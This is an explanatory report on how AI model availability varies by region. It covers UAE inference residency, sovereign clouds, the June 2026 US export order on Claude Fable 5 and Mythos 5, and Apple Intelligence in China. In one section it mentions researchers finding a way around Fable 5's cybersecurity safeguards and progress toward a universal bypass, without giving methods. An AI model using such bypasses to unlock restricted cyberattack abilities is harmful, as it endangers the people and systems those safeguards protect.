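Some features arrived later than the models. By November, OpenAI's list of exclusions no longer included image generation, but it still included improved memory, so ChatGPT could use only the older saved memories. OpenAI's internal search index was unavailable throughout, so ChatGPT could search the web only through outside companies, and not at all if an administrator had turned that off.

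This list applies only to workspaces that an organisation has set up with inference residency, not to everyone in the Emirates. On the same day in late November, a company that required local processing could have used GPT-5.6 while another in the same Dubai office building used GPT-6.2. Local processing doesn't always mean an older model. OpenAI lists no model restrictions for inference residency in Europe or the United States, where it has many more customers and has offered the service for longer.

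### What other cloud companies offer locally

Microsoft gives customers of its cloud catalogue a choice of how far their requests may travel. These were the newest numbered GPT models for general use that three of its regions offered in June 2026 on its standard pay-per-use terms:

| Customer's region | Processed anywhere | Processed anywhere in the EU | Processed only in that region |
|---|---|---|---|
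| Sweden Central | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.1 |
| Germany West Central | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | None |
| UAE North | GPT-5.4 | Does not apply | None |

A customer who insisted on the German region could get only an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for tasks such as search. The Emirati region had embedding models and Whisper, which transcribes speech, so neither region had a model that could answer questions. Customers who allow processing over a larger area usually get a better choice of models, but there are exceptions. A German customer who allowed processing anywhere in the EU could use GPT-5.5, a newer model than Microsoft offered the same customer with worldwide processing. Microsoft has separate lists for customers who reserve capacity in advance.

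A local version can arrive quickly, as it did in India. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (August 18, 2026) announced that customers could use GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna with all inference inside the country. AWS spreads the requests between regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. Luna had launched on Bedrock only 36 days earlier, and OpenAI's own Emirati service still had only GPT-5.2. The announcement didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol.

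Customers in Frankfurt, Paris and the Emirates could use Luna on Bedrock only with worldwide routing. Europe's rules on moving personal data abroad are at least as strict as India's, so the law alone can't explain why India had a local option and Europe didn't. The cloud company also has to decide where there is enough demand to justify installing the chips. It can charge more for separation, as AWS does in its US government regions, where Luna costs 20% more than it does with processing in a single ordinary region.

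### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

A sovereign cloud goes further than inference residency by keeping a data-centre service legally and technically separate, so that one country or bloc controls it. Amazon opened the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg on January 15, 2026, with a planned investment of €7.8 billion. German companies with EU-based staff operate it, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU* (2026).

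Mustafa Isik, who leads AWS's technical work on sovereign clouds, says in a promotional presentation, *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (2026), that the service has no critical dependencies on AWS infrastructure outside the EU. Authorised European employees have their own access to a replica of the source code needed to maintain it. In principle, the service could run indefinitely if its links to the rest of the world failed.

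AWS tested this on October 24 by disconnecting the sovereign cloud from its global network and from a system that transfers the company's operational data. It sent the affected traffic over the public internet. Customers' applications kept running for several hours, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AWS* (2026), a Greek account of AWS's announcement. A model offered in this cloud must have a complete copy of its weights in Brandenburg, because the cloud can't depend on servers in Oregon when it is busy.

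In May 2026 Amazon announced more models for the sovereign cloud "in the coming months". Fröhlich and Söldner's *AWS Sovereign Cloud* lists Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run them. OpenAI's open-weight models are separate from the GPT models in ChatGPT.

*AWS, 유럽 소버린 클라우드에 구글 '젬마4' 정식 제공* (최, 2026) reported on September 25 that AWS had made three versions of Google's Gemma 4 available in its European Sovereign Cloud. AWS processes all requests to them in Brandenburg and doesn't offer global routing. Gemma was the first open-weight family in the sovereign cloud, so the Mistral and OpenAI models announced in May can't have been available there before Gemma.

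It is less certain that Nova 2 Lite has arrived in Brandenburg. The model had been in AWS's ordinary regions since December 2025, but in early November 2026 AWS's *Nova 2 Lite* still didn't include Brandenburg in its table of regions. That is fairly good evidence that the model was late, though AWS could have been slow to update the table.

None of these announcements lists Claude as available in the sovereign cloud. AWS's page about Bedrock there refers customers to AWS's general tables instead of listing the models. Claude's availability in Brandenburg is therefore unconfirmed, and Gemma 4 is the clearest example of a model customers can use there. Europeans who accept AWS's ordinary EU regions have a much better choice of models. EUrouter's *AWS Bedrock*, a reseller's catalogue limited to processing in the EU, lists 41 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

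AWS's *Gemma 4 models now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced the models for the ordinary cloud on June 10, and AWS's *Gemma 4 26B-A4B* lists Frankfurt among the regions that offered one of them. Customers of the sovereign cloud in Brandenburg waited about 15 weeks longer. Both data centres are in Germany, so the delay came from the type of cloud, not the country.

Separation can delay whole products as well as models. In September Amazon released a desktop version of its office assistant, Quick, and promoted the controls it gives administrators. But Dina (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Quick is now available on desktop* that Quick was not on the sovereign cloud's list of services.

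The United States has isolated clouds of its own. In November 2025, AWS opened Bedrock in its Secret region, which is for classified government work. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) lists three launch models, two from Amazon and Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5. The commercial Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a snapshot date of September 29, so the government version arrived less than two months later. Because that version has a separate name, Anthropic could give it different weights without breaking its rule on model IDs.

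### Why local versions lag

OpenAI gives no reason for the delay in the Emirates, and Amazon gives none for the one in Brandenburg. Several causes are plausible, some with more evidence than others.

A shortage of chips fits the Emirati case best. Every model needs a minimum number of servers to hold its weights, even if few people use it. If the minimum is 10, a worldwide service with 10,000 servers can run 20 models on 2% of them. A local site with 100 servers could hold at most 10 models, and would then have no spare servers for busy hours. The sensible choice for the local site is to install a few models and replace them less often. OpenAI expanded from one model to two and then to a whole family, as one would expect if it was adding capacity.

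AWS's *Regional availability* warns that processing in one region is limited to that region's capacity, and in December 2026 Amazon described AI computing power as "constrained due to surging demand". Amazon also appears to have started with modest hardware in Brandenburg. Its *Sovereignty without compromise* announced servers there with Nvidia's L4 chip, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. The largest Gemma 4 model on Bedrock has about 31 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 62 gigabytes, so three L4s would be needed just to hold them. Frontier models are probably many times larger. This is only a rough indication, however, because AWS may run Bedrock on other chips.

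Certification is a weaker explanation. Outside auditors were still examining the sovereign cloud when it opened, and national security authorities were assessing it. Some customers can't use a service until such checks are complete. AWS's programming tool Kiro, for example, reached the US government regions in February 2026 but became eligible for work with American health records only in May. But these checks often apply to the service as a whole, and nobody at AWS has said they delayed a particular model.

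Governments can also withhold permission. The United States controls exports of advanced chips, and in June 2026 it applied its export powers to models as well. Claude Fable 5 launched on Bedrock on June 9, and three days later Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access. Permission could matter a great deal for a data centre in the Gulf, but there is no direct evidence that a lack of it held back GPT-5.6 in the Emirates. It is an especially poor explanation for Gemma 4, because anyone could already download that model's weights.

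The most distinctive problem is that someone could copy secret weights from hardware the developer doesn't control. They could then run the model without the developer's safety classifiers, and the developer couldn't take the copy back. Developers therefore have good reason to be slow to install their best models at new sites. Claude first became available in customers' own data centres on December 2, 2026, according to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026). AWS had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Customers supply the building and power, but AWS installs and runs the machines, which are designed so that their operators can't see the data being processed.

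The risk of theft may partly explain why open-weight models, whose weights are already public, came to Brandenburg before Claude. It can't be the whole explanation, because AWS operates the sovereign cloud itself and already runs Claude in its ordinary European regions. Loss of control may matter as much. When Anthropic wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June, it could ask AWS. The sovereign cloud is designed so that no one outside the EU can control its operations, so a withdrawal there would depend on European staff. They must follow European law, and customers or regulators might tell them to keep the model running.

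Developers' safety rules can also conflict with the privacy that these customers want. For the class of models that includes Claude Fable 5, Anthropic requires all inputs and outputs to be retained for 30 days, and customers must agree to share data before they can use the model. In the sovereign cloud, AWS by default doesn't store Gemma 4 prompts or answers or share them with the model's developer. 최 notes that AWS may keep limited data from some models to detect abuse, so the two sets of rules could be reconciled. But a ministry that chose the sovereign cloud to keep outsiders from seeing its documents may not want a model on those terms.

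These causes can act together. Secrecy and export permission hardly apply to Gemma 4, yet it became available in Brandenburg 15 weeks after Frankfurt. That gap is a rough estimate of the delay that capacity, engineering and low priority can cause without the other two.

### What local processing does to the four claims

Customers who require local processing do not have the same choice of models in every country. In August 2026, such a customer could choose GPT-5.6 Luna in India through AWS, but only GPT-5.2 in the Emirates through OpenAI. The choice depends on the place, the seller and the type of cloud together, since Frankfurt and Brandenburg, both in Germany, also had different lists.

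The claim about defaults fails because a workspace that could run only GPT-5.2 couldn't have had a newer model as its default. Behaviour also differed enough to notice without statistics. In August, employees in these Emirati workspaces couldn't generate pictures with ChatGPT, while employees using the ordinary service could.

The evidence is consistent with each model name having the same weights everywhere, but it is indirect. OpenAI and AWS use the ordinary model names for their local deployments, and neither has announced separate training for them. The name "GPT-5.2" is slightly ambiguous, because OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and doesn't specify which version it installed in the Emirates. Any resulting difference in weights would come from the version installed, not from separate training for the Emirates.

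Companies have a reason to serve different weights at small sites. Rounding each weight from two bytes to one would halve the memory a model needs, which is most useful where chips are scarce. There is no public evidence that any provider has done this in the Emirates or Brandenburg.

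## Claude Mythos and the US export order of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut Fable 5 down everywhere, including on Amazon. Both versions used the same underlying model, but an organisation's country helped determine whether it could use Mythos as well as Fable.

### Selected partners, mostly American

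Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Claude Mythos, in April 2026. The model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that Anthropic didn't sell it to the public. Roughly 50 organisations got it through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. By June, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

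Most of these partners were American. VietNamNet's *Thêm 150 tổ chức tại 15 quốc gia được sử dụng*, which draws on the Financial Times, names Microsoft, Apple, Oracle and JPMorgan Chase among those with early access. Until shortly before June, the only known user outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute evaluated Mythos in April and found that it could carry out complex cyberattacks that might take human experts days. Banks, regulators and governments elsewhere lobbied for access, or at least for a report on what Anthropic had found.

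heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that the European Union had been asking for access to Mythos since April. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Anthropic declined that spring to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Anthropic reportedly declined because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP also reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to a new model.

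Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to ask for access to Mythos, as Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. They met Anthropic on May 29. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

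The offer didn't give ENISA immediate access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explained that the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the terms were still open. The Next Web added that the two sides hadn't settled whether ENISA would pay. Other Glasswing participants paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

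On June 2 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements first. Hindustan Times' *India joins global cyber elite as Anthropic expands ultra-powerful ‘Mythos’ AI* listed 14 of the countries:

- Canada, Australia and New Zealand
- France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden
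- India, Japan and South Korea

The new members reportedly included Samsung, the payments network Swift, NATO and ENISA. Anthropic cited their importance, not their nationality, as the reason for choosing them. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### Two names for one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was available only to Glasswing partners, who could upgrade to it from Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the two "the same underlying model" in its launch announcement and charged the same price for both.

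Their weights are probably identical, since most of the difference between them appears to be in the safety classifiers, which are part of the serving stack. Anthropic planned to let some biologists use the model with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards still on. Switching classifiers on and off is a much easier way to offer such combinations than training a version for each group.

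Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may not have identical weights. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that some of Fable 5's defences involve training the model to decline dangerous requests. If Mythos 5 had the same training, the two could share weights. If Anthropic trained only Fable 5 this way, or trained Mythos 5 to refuse less, their weights would differ, though "the same underlying model" could still be a fair description. Anthropic's announcements don't specify which it did.

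The test results fit the simpler explanation. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions where no classifier intervenes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers the versions released in November, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The company attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

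Giving one set of weights two names wouldn't break Anthropic's rule on model IDs, because two IDs can refer to the same snapshot. The claim that every country has the same choice of models is harder to support, because a company in Lisbon that could buy Fable 5 might have no way to get Mythos 5.

### When Opus 4.8 answers instead

Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 is a less capable model with its own weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), it lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

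Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too. At launch, most questions about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. Suppose a student in Nairobi and a student in Boston both ask Fable 5 for help with an essay on Roman roads. Fable's weights produce both answers. If they then ask how a virus assembles its outer shell, Opus 4.8 will probably answer both. The content of the question determines which weights respond, regardless of the student's country.

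This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's early data. The loss of quality varies with the task. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5, with the fallback on, first on its general index, four points above Opus 4.8. The safeguards matter far more on cyberattack tasks, where Fable 5 made no progress when Anthropic tested it with flagged requests blocked outright.

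A user's country can still indirectly affect which weights produce an answer. Location had no effect on the classifier, but it affected who could use Mythos 5, the version without it. In July 2026, an approved American security team could ask Mythos 5 to analyse an exploit and get an answer from the Mythos weights. A team in Lisbon with access only to Fable 5 would probably have got an answer to the same request from Opus 4.8.

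The dividing line also moves over time. On July 1 Fable 5 came back with a stricter classifier that flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. A programmer who asked the same debugging question in June and July could have got answers from different weights in the same country. Anthropic loosened the rules in September. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, the new safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests and let users look for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1 but not develop exploits.

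### An order about nationality

The government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

A geoblock like the one on Grok couldn't have satisfied this order. The order allowed an American in Berlin to use Fable 5 but barred an Indian engineer in San Francisco. An internet address, a billing address or a phone's position can show roughly where people are, but not their citizenship. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

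The order distinguished between Americans and foreigners, but it left both groups with the same choice of models because neither could use Fable 5.

*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the American companies Dragos and Cisco could still use Mythos Preview, an earlier version that Anthropic's account of the order doesn't mention. It also described ENISA as cut off. ENISA may have lost only the prospect of access, since it had no working access when Anthropic made its offer less than two weeks earlier.

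The law firm Greenberg Traurig saw the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to determine users' nationality. A provider with such controls could obey a similar order by blocking only foreigners. Nationality would then affect which models people could use much more than it did in June.

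### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government acted on national security grounds after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. It feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards and misuse the model, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The shared model helps explain this concern. Fable 5 was available to the public, and Anthropic rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the weights are the same, only the safeguards keep Fable users from accessing those abilities. Anthropic had also acknowledged that probably no developer can make a model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. In a brief round of testing before the launch, the UK's AI Security Institute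 had made progress towards a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities.

Anthropic replied that the reported technique was narrow and exposed none of the abilities specific to Mythos. It checked the report and found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Nobody had found a universal bypass. Anthropic argued that government recalls over weaknesses this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

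Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and at first the government offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set by statute and based on technical facts.

Anthropic made the stronger public case on the narrow technical question, because it named the other models it had tested and the government published no comparable evidence. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have known things it couldn't publish. The new classifier, which Anthropic trained in close cooperation with the government, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but that doesn't settle the question. The government could take it as proof that the safeguards had needed work, while Anthropic still considered the original weakness minor.

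Nationality was also a poor measure of the danger. An American criminal could have used the same bypass as a foreign one, and the order stopped trusted defenders in allied countries from using Mythos 5. But export controls gave the government a power it could use immediately, and according to Bove, Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable.

### The staged return

The government let the less restricted version return first, to a small group of American users:

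| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Released to the public | Released to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| June 26 | Still off | US government approves its return for selected US organisations |
| June 30 | Export controls lifted | Export controls lifted |
| July 1 | Back for users worldwide | Back for the approved US organisations |

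Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the June 26 approval in a letter described in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). He cited "significant progress" on the risks and allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". More than 100 US companies and federal agencies qualified, according to Bove.

OpenAI accepted a similar limit without a formal order. The same day, at the administration's request, it restricted the preview of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved.

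Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and API on July 1 and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Customers who relied on those clouds to keep their data in a particular region may therefore have waited longer.

Lifting the controls didn't restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing's foreign members. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on access for other partners, both American and foreign. For a time, a power company in Ohio could have had Mythos 5 while an equally well-vetted one in Germany had only Fable 5 because of its country.

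### Mythos outside the United States by December

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access to Mythos 5 around the start of September. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported the access on September 10, and The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed the agency was testing the model. The terms allow only defensive use. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA had not received the newer Mythos 5.1 and that, according to a source, neither had the UK's AI Security Institute. At the time, anyone in the United Arab Emirates could buy Fable 5.1, according to tbreak.

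The export order caused only part of ENISA's wait. Talks on secure access had begun before June 12, and the two sides spent months negotiating what ENISA could do with the model. On August 2 the Commission also gained power under the AI Act to demand access to AI models. That may have strengthened its position, but the Commission credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic.

An indirect way to use Mythos 5 was available before ENISA's access became public. On August 21 Anthropic started running Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code for flaws, on Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of problems and suggested fixes but can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offered this to all Enterprise customers and named no excluded countries. A company in Madrid could apparently have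 had its code checked by Mythos 5 in August without being a Glasswing member.

Anthropic doesn't publish a list of Mythos users by country. This is the public evidence for direct access outside the United States:

| Who | Version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview | It published an evaluation in April |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | The Commission confirmed it in September |
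| Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, India | Mythos 5.2 | The company announced it in November |
| Glasswing partners in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview | Anthropic announced the expansion in June, but not who had access after the order |

The only evidence that the Indian company Data Ingenious has access to Mythos 5.2 is its own statement. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed its level of access or what it had run so far. The claim is plausible because foreign organisations no longer needed a Glasswing invitation by then.

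Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a three-tier programme that has taken applications since October. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open even to individuals on a paid plan. Red Team Access lets organisations carry out authorised attacks to test their defences, and Specialized Access extends this to critical systems such as power grids. The published criteria don't require American nationality. Individuals can prove their identity with a national identity card, which the United States doesn't issue, so Anthropic evidently expects foreign applicants. However, it excludes companies under Chinese control.

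Under the programme, one model name can also come with different safeguards. Two teams using Mythos 5.2 may get different answers to the same question because one has Defense Access and the other Red Team Access. This applies within a country as much as between countries.

American public bodies still have an advantage. Anthropic has made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon Bedrock on Amazon's GovCloud, where approved customers can use it for work covered by US arms-export rules, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Across Bedrock as a whole, the verification programme is open only to organisations exempt from Anthropic's data-retention rules, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety alerts.

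The US government also takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. An Italian team that wants to use Mythos to test interbank transfer systems must therefore pass a review that involves the US government.

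## AI products sold in mainland China

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't offer their ordinary Claude models, ChatGPT or Gemini, respectively, in mainland China. Anthropic also doesn't let companies under Chinese control apply for Mythos. Foreign companies that build such models into phones or cars need a substitute for Chinese customers, and they usually keep their own brand on the product. For example, iPhones in the United States can pass difficult questions to ChatGPT, while the version of Apple's AI functions due in China in December 2026 can pass them to Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

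### Filing, registration and content duties

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), providers must protect security and personal data, respect "core socialist values" and avoid generating content the authorities prohibit. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a public chatbot presumably can, the provider must also carry out an assessment and get the service onto an official list.

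A provider normally files a generative AI service with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, or 国家网信办). An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a separate registration with a local office. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services and 435 registered apps or functions at the end of 2025. By October 31, 2026, the totals were 1,245 and 955, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). These totals count services and apps or functions, not models or companies.

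Apps must also display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use, either prominently or on the product's details page. Users in China should therefore be able to find out whose model an app uses, although the name needn't identify the exact version of the weights.

Under an earlier set of rules on synthetic text, sound and images, both the provider of a service and the company that supplies its technology (the "technical supporter") must file their algorithms if the service can influence public opinion, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). Developers can meet the content duties by training a model to avoid a subject, filtering its answers, or both. DeepSeek's published weights make it possible to distinguish training from filtering.

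A foreign brand has a strong incentive to use a model that is already on the list. According to MacTech's *It's official* (2025), a senior CAC official said in late 2024 that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" unless they worked with a local firm, but that the process would be simple for device makers that used approved Chinese models. The official did not say that the law forbade foreign companies from using their own models, although some reports describe Chinese models as compulsory for Apple.

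### Providers that stay out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a list of the places where they offer their models, and none of the lists includes mainland China. So Anthropic isn't trying to sell Claude there, whether or not the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would approve it.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional ban to cover ownership. It stopped serving organisations that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever those organisations operate. A Singapore software firm majority-owned by a Beijing group can't buy Claude under this rule, but an independent Singapore firm can, so the choice of models can differ between companies in the same country.

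Microsoft has been a partial exception. In 2024, when OpenAI began blocking users in China from its API, Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, on servers outside mainland China. A manufacturer in Shanghai with such a contract would probably have used the same weights as other Azure customers in the same server region. It couldn't simply have offered the Chinese public a chatbot built on the model, because the chatbot would have come under the 2023 rules. Microsoft may have changed these terms since.

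When a provider is absent from China, customers there don't have the same choice of models as customers elsewhere. This doesn't contradict the claim that each model name refers to the same weights everywhere, because there is no Chinese copy of Claude to compare with the others. Someone in Beijing who reaches Claude through a virtual private network is using Anthropic's servers outside China.

### Whose models Apple uses

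Apple Intelligence is a set of AI functions built into iPhones, iPads and Macs. It can summarise notifications, rewrite text, translate calls and remove objects from photos. Apple launched it in the United States in 2024 and later rebuilt it on Google's Gemini models, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. Users can also connect it to ChatGPT, but only where OpenAI offers ChatGPT.

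Qwen's role in the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence is the best established. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the partnership with Apple in February 2025, and the company confirmed in July 2026 that Qwen would be included. The evidence for Baidu's role was weaker at first. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026) reported that an unnamed source had told Reuters Apple would use models from both companies. A test version released in November then showed that image search used Baidu.

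The product also includes Apple's own models. In August 2026 Reuters reported that Apple had trained a language model specifically for China with Alibaba's support (carried by The Indian Express as *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*). The report relied on three unnamed people, and neither company commented. It was unclear how Apple's model would work alongside Qwen. According to the report, Apple would be the first foreign company with Beijing's approval to offer its own AI model in China.

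If the report is right, Apple has gone beyond swapping models and made separate weights for China. The evidence is about as strong as Semafor's for the Emirati ChatGPT. Global Times' *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market* likewise says the Chinese version runs on Apple's own generative models, with Qwen integrated, but doesn't mention special training for China.

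Apple's model may also have a separate filter. Under a plan reported in 2025, Apple's own models would run on the device and Alibaba would add a layer to censor their output, according to BGR's *Apple Intelligence Will Launch In China With Alibaba's New AI Model*. TechNode reported that code in a later test version of Apple's iPhone software, consistent with this plan, describes a security mechanism from an unnamed local company that the phone downloads and updates automatically. Requests would stay on the device. With this mechanism, Apple could change what the phone blocks without changing the model's weights.

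In a hands-on test of the November version, IT之家's *国行 Apple 智能首批上线核心功能汇总* found that users had to log into a Qwen account before they could use Qwen to write text, create images or answer questions. Visual Intelligence, which identifies things through the phone's camera, uses both Qwen and Baidu. Qwen responds when the user taps the button for asking a question, and Baidu looks for similar images when they tap the search button.

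### Two years of approvals

One night in March 2026, Apple Intelligence accidentally appeared in the settings of some iPhones in China before it had permission, and then disappeared. A Shanghai lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* thought Apple risked administrative penalties. The episode suggests that the functions were kept off iPhones in China largely by a switch that Apple controlled.

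The CAC added Apple's service to its list on July 15, along with six other phone-based services, including Samsung's and Huawei's, according to Daring Fireball's *Apple Intelligence OK’d to Launch in China* (2026). Apple needed further approval before it could launch. In October the industry ministry approved the use of Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, Alibaba's image and video generator, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*. The permits covered new and older iPhones. In early November Apple's filing was extended to tablets and laptops, according to a headline in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

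Apple released the first test version for developers on November 4 as part of iOS 27.3, an update to the iPhone's operating system. A third followed on December 1, with the public release due that month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026). In early December 2026, the authorities had approved Apple Intelligence and developers in China were using it, but Apple had not yet released it to the general public.

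### What Chinese users get

The Chinese version of Apple Intelligence has many of the same functions as the foreign one, but not the newest. 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026) lists live translation, writing tools, photo clean-up, email summaries and custom emoji among the functions in the first test version. It notes that Siri AI, the new version of Apple's voice assistant, is missing, as are the other functions Apple announced for 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026) adds that Image Playground, Apple's picture generator, would be missing and text generation would be limited.

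| Function | Chinese version | Version elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Outside model for difficult questions | Qwen | ChatGPT, where available |
| Image search through Visual Intelligence | Baidu | Google |
| Siri AI | Missing | Available as a beta |
| Image Playground | Missing | Available |
| Genmoji (custom emoji) | Older version | Newer version |

Some early users complained that Siri still returned Baidu search results when they wanted an answer, or ended the conversation if they declined to use Qwen. A blogger collected these complaints about the first test version, so Apple may have fixed the problems since. The complaints are also poor evidence about whether the weights differ, because Apple withheld Siri AI from China and Chinese users were comparing an older assistant with the one in Apple's foreign advertising.

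A fair comparison would also require the same type of phone. Apple says Apple Intelligence can take up to 14 gigabytes of storage on its newer and more powerful devices, compared with 8 gigabytes on other supported iPhones, iPads and Macs. The more powerful devices evidently download more or larger models. Two iPhones in the same city may therefore contain different weights, and a tester who compared a new iPhone in Chicago with an older one in Shanghai could mistake a difference in hardware for a difference between countries.

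### Device, account or location

Before the public launch, the place where someone bought the device mattered most. In early November these were Apple's rules:

- A device bought in mainland China couldn't use Apple Intelligence, whatever the owner's account or location.
- A device bought elsewhere lost it only if the owner was in mainland China and also had an account registered there.

A phone bought in Shenzhen had no Apple Intelligence even when its owner took it to Paris, but a phone bought in Hong Kong kept the feature in Shenzhen if the owner had a Hong Kong account. heise's *Apple devices from China* reported that the restriction on mainland phones was much stricter than Apple's earlier block in the European Union, which people could get around by creating an American App Store account.

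Apple has promised that supported devices already sold in mainland China will be able to activate a "core set" of functions there after the launch. BGR reported in 2025 that the Chinese requirements would apply only to devices bought in China, so a phone bought in Hong Kong would keep the original version. If Apple follows that plan, two people using Apple Intelligence in Shenzhen could get answers to the same question from different companies' models, depending on where they bought their phones. It is less clear what would happen if a phone bought in Shenzhen were used in Paris.

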